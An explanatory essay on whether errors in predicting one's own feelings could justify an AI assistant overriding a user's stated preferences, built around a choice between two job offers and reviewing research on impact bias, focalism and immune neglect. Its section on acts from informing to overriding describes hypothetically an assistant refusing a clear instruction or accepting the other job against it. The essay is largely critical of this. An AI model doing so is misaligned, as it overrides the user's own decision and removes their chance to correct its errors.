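# Affective forecasting errors as grounds for AI overriding people's stated preferences

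## The argument for setting stated preferences aside

Affective forecasts are people's predictions of their own future feelings, such as how happy a promotion will make them or how long a divorce will hurt. Psychologists have compared these forecasts with what people later feel and found systematic errors. An AI assistant acts on what its user says they want, and people often want things because of how they expect to feel. If a user's expectation is wrong and a machine can make a better forecast, perhaps the assistant should follow that forecast and give the user's stated preferences less weight, or none.

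*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, includes a survey question about a choice between two jobs that are the same in almost every way except hours and pay. One pays $80,000 a year, keeps reasonable hours and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on an average work night. The other pays $140,000 but starts at unusual hours and leaves time for only around 6 hours of sleep. Suppose that a user with both offers tells an assistant to accept the $140,000 job, but the assistant predicts from years of the user's messages and sleep records that the user will be less happy in it.

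The instruction is clear, and the user has read both offers and knows the better-paid job means less sleep. They would lose 7.5 hours over five work nights, a whole night's sleep every week, in exchange for $60,000 a year. Plenty of sensible people would take that trade, but the user may be wrong about how it will feel once they are living with it.

Writers on AI have begun to ask what an assistant should do in this position. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI for human flourishing, raises the question of when a system may constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, but leaves the answer to future research. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimized for well-being, criticizes many assistants for treating respect for autonomy as just following prompts, though it also calls for guidance that stops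 short of paternalism. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues only that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, and takes no position on whether they should aim to improve it.

### Five premises

The case for letting the assistant's forecast prevail needs five premises:

1. People systematically mispredict how outcomes will make them feel.
2. These errors change what people say they prefer.
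3. The assistant predicts the feelings better than the user does.
4. The user holds the preference for the sake of those feelings.
5. Whoever knows that a preference rests on such an error may set it aside.

According to this argument, the user in the job case overrates the pleasure of the extra money or underrates the misery of short nights. With an accurate forecast, which the assistant has, they would have asked for the $80,000 job. They want the $140,000 job only because they expect a happier life in it, so the assistant may act on the choice they would have made had they known.

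Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with ordinary mistakes of fact. A traveller asks for a ticket on the nine o'clock train because they believe it is the fast one, but the ten past nine overtakes it. A clerk who books the later train has given the traveller what they wanted. The argument treats choosing the job as the same kind of mistake. This comparison depends on premise 4, because the traveller cares about arriving early and has no attachment to nine o'clock.

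### Four kinds of utility

The word "feelings" is too imprecise for this kind of argument. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several meanings that economists and philosophers have given to "utility", four of which are relevant here.

Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice. If the user picks the $140,000 job, that job has the higher decision utility for them, whatever their reasons. Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel. It includes the user's picture of the first month's pay and their guess that they will soon get used to the alarm clock.

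Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, moment by moment, while the person lives through it. In the better-paid job, it includes both tiredness on a Tuesday morning and the ease of paying a dentist's bill without checking the bank balance first. Remembered utility is how the person later judges the experience, for instance when a friend asks three years on whether the job was any good.

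In these terms, premise 1 describes a gap between predicted and experienced utility, and premise 2 adds that decision utility follows the faulty prediction. The terms also reveal an ambiguity in premise 3. A user who was tired on most days may still look back fondly on a job that ended in a promotion. An assistant that correctly predicts fewer good hours has therefore not predicted that the user will judge the job a mistake, and someone has to decide which forecast should count. Kahneman and his co-authors built a formal theory for adding up the utility of each moment, but it does not establish whether the user should be guided by the total.

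### Where each premise can fail

Premise 1 claims that people's errors are systematic, meaning that they tend in particular directions. If the errors scattered evenly in all directions, an assistant would have no general reason to suspect any particular forecast. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) groups the known biases by whether they concern the intensity of a feeling, its duration, or the projection of present tastes onto the future. But premise 1 is about people in general, and the assistant is dealing with one person. A user who has worked night shifts for ten years may know exactly what six hours of sleep does to them.

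Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. The user might expect twice as much joy from the $140,000 job as it will bring and still be right that it will make them happier than the other job. That would be a level error, a wrong forecast of how much an option will affect one's feelings. The argument requires a ranking error, a forecast that puts the wrong option first. It also requires that people choose based on their forecasts. In *Affective Forecasting*, the psychologists Wilson and Gilbert (2003) support this with research on purchases and gambles, but they write that they "assume" the same holds for marriage and careers, which includes the job example.

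Premise 3 is comparative, so evidence of human bias is not enough to establish it, since the assistant's forecast may be even worse than the user's. If the premise is true, though, it removes an old defence of free choice. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay critical of AI-designed choices, argues that liberals in the line of Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice because the chooser knows best, and that AI upsets this defence by knowing better, even about what she will want next year. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), an earlier study of estimating people's emotional responses to videos, more modestly presents such predictions as a way to improve the measurement of well-being. Estimating how a viewer responds to a clip is also a different task from forecasting one person's next three years at work.

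The researchers whose psychology the argument relies on disagree about premise 4. Wilson and Gilbert maintain that people really want to know how happy they will be in the future, and that many questions about events are proxies for that one. On this view, a user who asks about salary is indirectly asking about happiness. Kahneman and colleagues are more careful, confining their analysis to situations where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, and they say outright that this does not cover every human outcome. The user may want the money to pay for a parent's care, and may expect to be tired and rather miserable while earning it. The assistant's forecast of the user's happiness could then be perfectly accurate but irrelevant to the reason for the choice.

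Premise 5 is a moral claim that could be false even if the other four were true. A case like one that Kahneman and colleagues use makes it appealing. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock when the toast comes out. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the two. Few people would object to a visitor who quietly unplugged the faulty one. But because the patient is indifferent, the visitor overrides no preference, and nobody can think of a reason why the patient might want the shock. The user with two job offers, by contrast, has given an explicit instruction and may have their own reasons for it.

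Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences like the patient's deserve respect, and suggest that the patient may differ less from the rest of us than people commonly assume. But they do not endorse paternalism. They write that their aim is to reject one argument against it, the claim that people generally know what is good for them. They think a sounder case for leaving people alone rests on the value of freedom and the high risk that those with coercive power will abuse it. Their work therefore gives premises 1 and 2 their strongest support from economics, but they explicitly reject premise 5.

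### From informing to overriding

"Setting aside" a preference can mean several different acts, and a justification for one may fall well short of the next.

The assistant's mildest option is to inform the user. It tells the user that its forecast favours the $80,000 job, explains why, and then accepts the $140,000 job as instructed. This requires only that the forecast be good enough to be worth hearing. It would be justified even if premises 4 and 5 were both false, since a user who is choosing for reasons other than happiness can ignore the forecast.

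Arguing goes further than mentioning a forecast. The assistant makes a case for the $80,000 job, answers objections and perhaps raises the matter again the next day. This pressure can sway a user who had made no mistake, so the assistant needs more confidence in its forecast to argue for it than to mention it. Arguing can also backfire, and *Position* cites research on reactance, people's tendency to push back against heavy-handed guidance.

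The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a proposal at this milder end. His "Choice Engines" are AI tools that help consumers overcome missing information and behavioural biases while leaving them a high degree of freedom to choose. They target what he calls internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves, such as those of a year of short nights. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he argues that such tools can improve welfare while preserving autonomy. In his earlier *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) he warns that self-interested actors might use the same technology to exploit the biases it was meant to correct. For example, a job platform paid by the employer offering $80,000 would have an obvious motive to conclude that its users need more sleep.

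The next case is discounting, which arises when instructions are vague. Suppose the user had said, "Take whichever offer is better for me. I'm leaning towards the money." The assistant has to fill a gap, and it can give this leaning less weight than a plain instruction and give its own forecast more weight. Doing so overrides no clear wish. Even so, discounting needs a stronger justification than open argument does, because the forecast now helps to decide the outcome and the user may never find out.

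If the instruction is clear, the assistant can refuse to send the acceptance. The user can still write the email themselves, so the decision remains theirs, but it takes extra effort, and how much depends on timing. If the assistant refuses one hour before the offer expires, while the user is asleep, the effect is nearly the same as turning the job down.

In the most extreme case, the assistant acts against the instruction by accepting the $80,000 job or declining the other. This is overriding in the full sense, acting against a stated preference for the sake of the person who holds it. If the forecast was wrong, the user may have no way to get the offer back. All five premises would have to hold for this user and these two jobs.

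Each of these acts needs a stronger justification than the one before it, because each gives the user less control over the decision and less chance to catch an error by the assistant.

### Origins of the idea

The idea that people pursue things that won't make them happy is much older than the psychological research on it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a poor man's son "whom heaven in its anger has visited with ambition". The boy finds his father's cottage too small and imagines that he would live at ease in a palace. He takes up a laborious profession to get there, and suffers more fatigue in the first month than he would have in a whole life without riches. Old and ill, he concludes that wealth and greatness are "trinkets of frivolous utility". He gave up present ease for money because he wrongly expected wealth to make him happy, and the user with the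 $140,000 offer may be about to do the same.

Smith did not want the error corrected, because he thought nature's deception keeps people industrious, and he credited it with agriculture, cities and the sciences. That defence rests on the benefit to everyone else, so it gives the poor man's son little reason to welcome his own error. The same chapter also raises a difficulty for premise 4. Smith noticed that people often care more about how well a thing is fitted to its purpose than about the purpose. His example is a man who sells a watch that loses two minutes a day, pays fifty guineas for a better one, and is no more punctual afterwards. Because the man cared more about the watch's accuracy than about being on time, he could not have decided whether to buy it from a forecast of his future punctuality.

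Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, but during the twentieth century economists came to infer utility from choices alone. Kahneman and colleagues report two standard reasons for the change: private experience can't be measured, and there is no need to measure it because rational people who want to maximize their pleasure will already be doing so. Tibor Scitovsky challenged the second reason in 1976, arguing that American consumers spend too much on comfort and too little on pleasure. He had no measurements of experience, so he could only appeal to his readers' intuitions.

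In the early 1990s, researchers moved from intuition to measurement. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, distinguished predicted utility from decision utility and experienced utility, and asked whether people can forecast their own liking for things. Kahneman (1997), in *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, explained why the answer matters. Economists had usually tested whether a person's preferences were consistent with one another. Kahneman proposed also judging choices by their results, including the experience they bring. By that standard, a user with perfectly consistent preferences can still choose badly.

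Wilson and Gilbert named the subject "affective forecasting". They point out that most early studies recorded people's predictions but not how the events made anyone feel, so they could not show whether the predictions were accurate. When researchers measured both, the error they found most often was that people overestimated how much events would affect their feelings.

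## Impact bias, immune neglect and focalism

Psychologists call this overestimation the impact bias. It applies to both the strength and the duration of an event's effect on a person's feelings, though researchers first named it the durability bias because they studied duration. The Happier Lives Institute notes that people are very accurate about whether something will feel good or bad. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) observe in *Immune Neglect* that most people know a weekend in Paris will be more enjoyable than gallbladder surgery. People are less accurate about how much an event will still matter to them months later.

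### How a forecast goes wrong

To forecast a feeling, a person imagines the event, notices how imagining it makes them feel, and projects that feeling forward in time, and they can make a mistake at each step. The user with two job offers imagines signing the $140,000 contract, feels a rush of pleasure, and expects to still feel some of it next spring.

People may imagine the wrong event, an error Gilbert and colleagues call misconstrual. Their example is "going blind", which can mean slowly losing one's sight to a congenital defect or suddenly losing it while rescuing a child from a fire. Similarly, a user considering a better-paid job may picture the salary and the desk but not the manager.

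People may also predict the wrong feeling because they can only consult their current state. Projection bias is the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. A hungry shopper buys food for the week as though the hunger would last all week, and a calm person finds it hard to picture how they will behave when frightened. A user who reads the offers after nine hours in bed is judging six-hour nights while fully rested. Projection bias can therefore make people underestimate an event's emotional effect as well as overestimate it. An assistant that scaled down all of its user's forecasts would make the underestimates worse.

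Most research on the impact bias concerns the last step, projecting the feeling forward. People tend to start from their first reaction and allow too little for the passage of time. They also overlook that they will find ways of coming to terms with the event and that the rest of their life will carry on around it.

### Getting over bad news

Assistant professors work for years towards a tenure decision, after which they either get a permanent post or, usually, lose their job. Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure and after being denied it. They also asked 47 people who had got tenure there in the previous ten years, and 20 who had been denied it, how happy they were in general.

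For the first five years after the decision, the forecasters expected to average 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. People who had been through the decision reported 5.24 and 4.71. The forecasters expected a gap of about two and a half points, but the actual gap was about half a point, too small to be statistically reliable in a group of this size. Their forecasts for the next five years were about right, so they knew they would get over it eventually but misjudged how soon.

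The study has obvious weaknesses. Only seven of its participants had been denied tenure in the previous five years, and Gilbert and colleagues urge caution about the result. The forecasts also came from different people than the reports of how the decision felt afterward. Perhaps the professors who most dread failure work hardest to avoid it, so those who are denied tenure tend to be the ones who mind least.

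To deal with that problem, the researchers followed the same people before and after an event that none of them could control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to fall to 4.07 if she lost. A month after the defeat, they rated it at 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George W. Bush, had also improved, which they had not expected. Bush had not yet taken office, so his actions as governor could not explain the change.

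Gilbert and colleagues attribute this kind of recovery to a "psychological immune system", the excuses, rationalizations and reinterpretations that people use to feel better about a bad result. Immune neglect is the failure to foresee how well these will help one get over a bad event. But a month is long enough for other things to cheer a voter up, so the election could not show that immune neglect was the cause.

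In a laboratory experiment, researchers told women students that they could earn $25 for trying out products if they passed a screening interview. Some believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions that had little to do with the job. Others believed that a panel of three would hear their answers to well-chosen questions and could reject them only unanimously. A rejection by one ill-informed stranger is easier to dismiss, but the applicants did not take this into account. Both groups expected to be about two points less happy, on a ten-point scale, ten minutes after a rejection. The researchers then rejected everybody. Ten minutes later, the applicants with the single judge were, on average, exactly as happy as when they arrived, while those with the panel were 1.26 points less happy.

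The event was fresh and its details were plain, so neither forgetting nor misconstrual can explain the result. The applicants' overestimation is very clear in the data, but the evidence that immune neglect caused it is weaker. That evidence depends on a comparison of 20 applicants with 19, and a broader statistical test of the same pattern was not significant. A companion experiment with a newspaper story about a child's death was also consistent with immune neglect. Readers were less upset when the story gave them someone to blame, and people who had read only a summary did not predict this difference.

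Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people don't notice how often they rationalize because rationalization works only while it goes unnoticed, and because dread can be useful. A student who knew how quickly they would get over failing an exam might not study for it. This resembles Adam Smith's defence of the poor man's son, except that here the person who makes the mistake also gets some of the benefit.

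Immune neglect applies only to bad events, because people don't need to recover from good ones. Consistent with this, when Gilbert and colleagues pooled their three field studies, the correlation that measured the bias was around 0.4 for bad outcomes and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. Single students even correctly forecast how happy they would be six months into a relationship. This weakens the argument about the job, because the user is suspected of expecting too much from something good.

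### Everything else that will be going on

Focalism is the tendency to think only of the event in question when forecasting one's feelings, and to forget everything else that will be happening in one's life. It can account for errors about good events as well as bad ones. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested it on college football fans in *Focalism* (2000).

In the autumn of 1997, researchers asked 263 fans at two rival universities in Virginia to rate their happiness on the Monday or Tuesday after games. The results made no reliable difference to their ratings. Fans at the University of Virginia were, if anything, slightly less happy after a win than after a loss. Some fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

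If fans mispredict their happiness because they forget about the rest of the week, reminding them of it should make their predictions more accurate. Two months before a 1996 game, the researchers gave some of 27 student fans a questionnaire, presented as a separate study, about a day that fell two days after the game. It asked how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, friends and so on, and then had them fill in the day hour by hour. Students who had not done this exercise predicted that on the day after a win they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale. Those who had done it predicted a rise of only 0.08. Virginia won, and neither group was any happier than usual the next day.

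The sample was small (27 people), and the direct test of whether the exercise improved accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. But similar exercises also moderated students' forecasts about a fatal accident in space and about victory in a war. Listing dull activities such as cooking worked as well as listing a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant ones. This suggests that the exercise works by reminding people how little they will think about the event, without their having to imagine other pleasures or annoyances offsetting it. Wilson and colleagues doubt that it would moderate forecasts about winning the lottery or becoming paralysed as much. The wording of researchers' questions may also affect the size of the bias they find, though this is disputed.

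In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman independently described nearly the same error. They called it the focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to whatever has their attention when they judge the whole. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own life satisfaction from −5 to +5, and others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

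After adjustment for the different make-up of the student bodies, Californians and Midwesterners differed in life satisfaction by 0.01 of a point. Midwesterners expected someone like themselves to be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians put the difference at 0.64. Both groups correctly predicted that Californians would be far happier with their winters (the actual difference was about four points), but they overestimated how much winters matter when people judge their lives as a whole.

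This study measured expectations about a similar student and did not follow anyone who moved. It also shows that people do not get used to everything. Midwesterners still disliked the cold after years of living with it, and Schkade and Kahneman remark that being cold and wet is unpleasant even when everyone else is cold and wet too.

### Illness and disability

Serious illness is a harder test of people's forecasts than football or weather. Haemodialysis patients, whose kidneys have failed, must regularly be attached to a machine that filters their blood. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared these patients with healthy people of the same age, sex, race and education. Both groups recorded their moods on handheld computers during an ordinary week, so the results did not depend on memory.

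On a scale from −2 to +2, patients' mood averaged 0.7 and healthy people's 0.8, according to Happier Lives Institute's summary. Healthy people predicted that their mood on dialysis would be −0.4, while patients made the opposite error and predicted that theirs would be 1.2 without kidney disease. Before the week began, both groups had also estimated their mood in a typical week, and the patients' average was slightly higher (0.78 against 0.67), according to the study's entry in the World Database of Happiness. The entry lists 49 respondents, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it was unlikely to miss one as large as the healthy people expected.

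*Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) describes how good and bad circumstances lose their emotional intensity, and studies of health suggest that people underestimate this effect. The Happier Lives Institute describes one study in which healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 9. People with conditions such as diabetes or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9, while the healthy people had expected 3.9. In another study, kidney transplant patients predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale a year later, but they then reported a rise of 15.

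Familiarity seems to improve these judgments. When Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the lives of paraplegics, those who had never known one thought bad moods outnumbered good ones by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought the reverse by 53% to 20%.

Adaptation may also depend on whether a person can hope for a change. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. As the researchers expected, patients whose colostomy was permanent adapted better than those who might later have it reversed. The patients with a chance of reversal were less satisfied with their lives, despite their better medical outlook.

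### Why experience does not correct the errors

Most adults have seen their candidate or team lose, and many have lost jobs, but they don't seem to learn from these experiences that they recover. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, found that people misremember what they predicted, which may help explain why.

Before the 39th Super Bowl, students predicted how happy they would be five days later if their team lost. The 19 supporters of the losing team who cared about the result had predicted 3.95 on a seven-point scale. They actually felt 4.89, and by then they remembered having predicted 4.47. Similarly, 73 supporters of John McCain overestimated how unhappy they would be with his defeat in the 2008 presidential election, and afterwards remembered making a milder prediction than they had. Misremembering their predictions in this way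 leaves people with very little evidence of their errors to learn from.

People's current mood seems to distort their memory of past expectations. In June 2008, Meyvis and colleagues asked students to recall how happy they had expected to be if Barack Obama won the Democratic nomination. Those listening to a cheerful piece by Mozart remembered expecting to be happier than those listening to a sombre one by Mahler did.

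In another of their experiments, forty students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be at the end of the semester with and without it. They expected it to make a large difference, but by then the students who had made their purchase were no happier than those who had not. On average, the students came to expect slightly less happiness from purchases. This change came mostly from those who remembered their predictions fairly well, while those who misremembered them badly hardly changed their minds.

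Other obstacles also make it harder to learn from forecasting errors. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people seldom make a forecast explicit enough for events to contradict it, and that they avoid what they dread, so they never find out that it would have been bearable. When they do notice an error, they draw a narrow lesson from it. For example, someone who finds a roller coaster less frightening than expected concludes that this one was lower than it looked. People can also misremember how they felt, rather than what they predicted. In an earlier study that Meyvis and colleagues cite, supporters of Bush and Gore remembered feeling as strongly about the 2000 election as they had expected to, although they had felt less strongly.

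These errors can be reduced, however. People with claustrophobia overestimate how frightened they will be in a small space, but Gilbert and colleagues cite experiments in which they became more accurate after a few rounds of predicting their fear and then facing it. Meyvis and colleagues found that reminding people of their past predictions can also help. In their study, students greatly overestimated how much one jellybean would affect their enjoyment of the next. The researchers later showed some of them their original predictions before asking a similar question about ice cream, and these students scaled back their expectations by nearly three times as much as the rest.

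An assistant with years of its user's messages could do something similar. Before the user accepted the $140,000 job, it could show them what they wrote before their last pay rise and six months after it. This would address the error that premise 1 describes while leaving the decision with the user.

### What the errors mean for the two jobs

The job offers are an almost ideal case for focalism because they differ in little except pay and hours. Happier Lives Institute describes a study of students who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories that differed a lot in their buildings but little in their social life. The students expected the buildings to affect their happiness more, even though they said when asked directly that social life mattered more. Likewise, comparing two contracts leaves out friends, family and health, which will have a lot to do with how the user feels on an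 ordinary day.

The user therefore probably overestimates what an extra $60,000 a year will do for their mood. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) similarly note that people who overestimate the pleasure of a new car might do better to spend their money on something else. But anyone who concentrates on the lost sleep can overestimate its effect in the same way, and an assistant that sends its user three paragraphs about sleep encourages that error. Schkade and Kahneman write, "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." They describe a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the question about happiness came first and 0.66 when the question about dates came first.

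They add that the illusion is less severe when the thing people focus on really is important. Their students ranked money well above the weather, and the list they ranked did not include sleep.

Immune neglect applies to whichever job disappoints, because the user will soon find reasons to be glad of their choice, such as the experience gained from work they dislike. But rationalizing the choice will not make them less tired. Happier Lives Institute suggests that people adapt poorly to conditions that keep demanding their attention, such as chronic pain, and short sleep may be another. If so, the user will get used to the higher salary faster than to the lost sleep, and their forecast is too optimistic about the better-paid job in particular. None of these experiments measured that. The results for colostomy patients also suggest that an employee who can resign at any time may settle into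 a job less well than one who cannot.

Both errors also affect how much an assistant could achieve by overriding its user. The table compares the differences people expected with the differences researchers found.

| Comparison | Scale | Expected difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or missing tenure, first five years | 1 to 7 | 2.48 | 0.53 |
| Living in California or the Midwest | −5 to +5 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.01 |
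| Being healthy or on dialysis | −2 to +2 | 1.2 (healthy people), 0.5 (patients) | 0.1 |
| Being healthy or having a chronic illness | 1 to 9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose the user is wrong about which job will make them happier and the assistant is right. If the choice resembles those in the table, overriding the user gains them roughly the difference in the last column, and that difference tends to be smaller when the evidence for premise 1 is stronger. The research that casts doubt on the user's forecast therefore also weakens the case for acting on the assistant's. Some case remains, because half a point on a seven-point scale is worth having if it lasts for years, and the averages may conceal a few people for whom the choice matters a great deal.

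A user who wakes to find that the assistant has declined the $140,000 job will probably get over it, and a defender of overriding might cite the impact bias to argue that the harm is therefore smaller than it seems. But people get over most of what others do to them, so this argument would excuse almost any interference. The user will also have $60,000 a year less to spend, however quickly their mood recovers.

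## When a forecasting error changes which option is better

The assistant professors who overestimated how much tenure would affect their happiness had no reason to prefer rejection. An AI with a perfect forecast could have told them to worry less, but it would have had no grounds to change their goal. They made a level error, a mistake about the size of an effect. Premise 2 requires a ranking error, in which a person puts the wrong option first.

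### How an order survives and how it flips

Every ranking error involves at least one level error, because correct forecasts would put the options in the right order, but many level errors don't change the order.

Suppose one holiday would raise a person's happiness by 2 points and another by 1, but the person forecasts gains of 6 and 3. Each forecast is three times the true figure, but the person still books the better holiday. An assistant that knew the true figures would book the same one, so it would have no reason to override the person's choice between the two.

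The same person may still be wrong to go away at all. If either holiday would use up savings, and they correctly predict that this will lose them 3 points, the better holiday looks like a net gain of 3 points but is really a net loss of 1. A person who exaggerates two options equally will still rank them correctly, but can choose wrongly when comparing one of them with something they judge accurately or underestimate.

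To choose between the two jobs, the user has to weigh money against sleep. Suppose that, compared with the $80,000 job, the $140,000 job's extra pay would add 1 point to the user's happiness and its short nights would take away 2, leaving them 1 point worse off. If the user forecasts +5 for the pay and −1 for the sleep, they expect to be 4 points better off and tell the assistant to accept the $140,000 job.

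More generally, let *m* be the true benefit of the money and *s* the true harm of the lost sleep. The user's forecast multiplies *m* by *a* and *s* by *b*. The $140,000 job is better if *m* > *s*, but it looks better if *am* > *bs*. When *a* and *b* are equal, the forecast always favors the better option, however much it exaggerates. When *a* is larger, the user wrongly takes the job whenever *s* is more than *m* but less than *a*/*b* times *m*. In the example, *a* is 5 and *b* is a half, so the user makes this mistake whenever the harm is between one and ten times the benefit. When *b* is larger, the user can wrongly turn the job down.

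The Happier Lives Institute observes that people are very accurate about whether something will feel good or bad, but this rules out only the crudest ranking errors. The user in the example predicts this correctly in both cases and is still wrong about the total.

### A dispute about the question

Some of the exaggeration in forecasting studies may come from how researchers word their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. After the event, researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that people who have just imagined an event take the first question to be about that event. On this account, people asked to imagine losing an election predict how they will feel when they think about the loss, and researchers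 compare that prediction with how they feel in general.

A person who misreads the question may be giving the right answer to a different one. This differs from focalism, in which the person understands the question but answers it wrongly.

Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, to imagine that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and John McCain's predicted 3.01 and 3.06. In the days after Obama won, the researchers again asked each student one of the two questions. Students asked about their happiness in general had overestimated the effect of the result, McCain's supporters by a great deal. Among students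 asked about their happiness with the result, McCain's supporters had predicted it accurately and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected.

The correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 for the question about the election result and 0.30 for the general question. The higher figure is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because it pools both candidates' supporters, and anyone could have guessed that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's.

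When the researchers showed another group of students the general question and asked how they had understood it, at least three-quarters chose the reading about the election. The researchers then tried to prevent the misreading. Before an exam, they asked some students how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and only then how happy they would feel in general. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Those who had answered only the general question were wrong about their general happiness by an average of 1.94 points, compared with 0.63 for those who had also answered the two extra questions. An assistant could ask a user who is comparing salaries the same questions in about a minute.

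Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They measured overestimation with Hedges's *g*, which expresses the difference between forecast and experience in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The overall overestimation was 0.55, but its size depended heavily on when and how researchers had asked people about their actual feelings.

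Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, used a faulty classification scheme, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some of the studies they did include. Wilson and Gilbert recalculated the two figures for questions about the event itself.

| What researchers asked about, and when | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
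|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The middle column gives the figures as first published; a correction to *Accuracy and artifact* appeared later. The right-hand column matters because Levine and colleagues had concluded that people predict their feelings about an event fairly accurately, and an error of half a standard deviation is hard to call accurate.

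Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies one at a time without stating a rule for all of them. They also pointed out that, even with these changes, overestimation was still larger for general questions after a delay. They wrote that their analysis was meant to test this claim, not to show that the impact bias does not exist. Each of the disputed figures is based on only seven studies, so neither is very secure.

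Wilson and Gilbert objected to putting studies in the "delayed" group when only a couple of minutes or a few unrelated questions came between the event and the report of how it felt, as Levine and colleagues had done. They thought this absurd, since people would obviously still be thinking about what had just happened. In response, Levine and colleagues gave 94 people a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and asked them to predict how bad reading the whole article would make them feel. The predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight afterwards averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the predictions. Readers who first answered two bland questions about the article averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral video for two minutes averaged 2.93.

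The experiment supports their coding, but it also supports Wilson and Gilbert's argument. If two minutes of neutral video weaken a feeling by about a third, an accurate forecast of its peak is little help in predicting how the person will feel in the months that follow.

The experiments on elections and exams are stronger evidence than the pooled figures because they changed the question and kept the event the same. They show that the usual procedure inflates the impact bias but doesn't fully explain it, since students with disappointing grades still overestimated their unhappiness after answering the clarifying questions. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, and a user choosing a job for the next three years would want to know how the job will affect theirs.

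The whole dispute is about level errors. Even the students who exaggerated most, those who answered only the usual question, did not get the order wrong. They predicted 4.42 for a grade lower than expected, 7.81 for the expected grade and 8.27 for a higher one. The students who got those grades reported 6.36, 6.45 and 6.55. The researchers could not tell the differences between these reported ratings from chance, so there was hardly a real order to predict.

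### Ranking people and ranking options

The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 articles, covering 16 studies and 1,074 people, in which the same person had made the forecast and later reported the feeling. They distinguished absolute accuracy, which is how close a forecast comes to the feeling, from relative accuracy, which is whether the people who expect to feel worst are the ones who do. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, one student expects to feel really awful about failing a test and feels awful, while another expects to feel moderately bad and feels mildly bad. Both overestimate how bad they will feel, but the student who expects to feel worse does feel worse.

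People did better by this standard than by the absolute one. Gosling gives the example of a clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive HIV test than they expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide which clients most need a counsellor. But the correlation between forecasts and feelings was modest, averaging 0.28 across the 16 studies, so forecasts explained less than a tenth of the variation in people's feelings.

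This compares one person with another, so it doesn't show that people rank their own options correctly. Two users might both pick the job that makes them less happy and still be right about which of them will mind it more. Premise 2 depends on whether a person can tell which of their own options will feel better.

Two studies from 2025 come closer to that. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, 209 people forecast each day how they would feel the next day, and rated their feelings nine times a day for a week. Another 69 people kept a two-week diary in which they named an upcoming unpleasant event, forecast how it would make them feel, and recorded that evening how it had felt. Participants could tell which days and events would feel better or worse than usual for them, and they made only small errors about exactly how good or bad they would feel. If people are this good at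 predicting which of their days will feel better, an assistant that assumed they had the order wrong would usually be mistaken.

But most people have lived through many Wednesdays, and they often know on Tuesday night about a dentist's appointment the next morning. Nobody in these studies forecast how they would feel in a new job, or compared a day they had with one they gave up.

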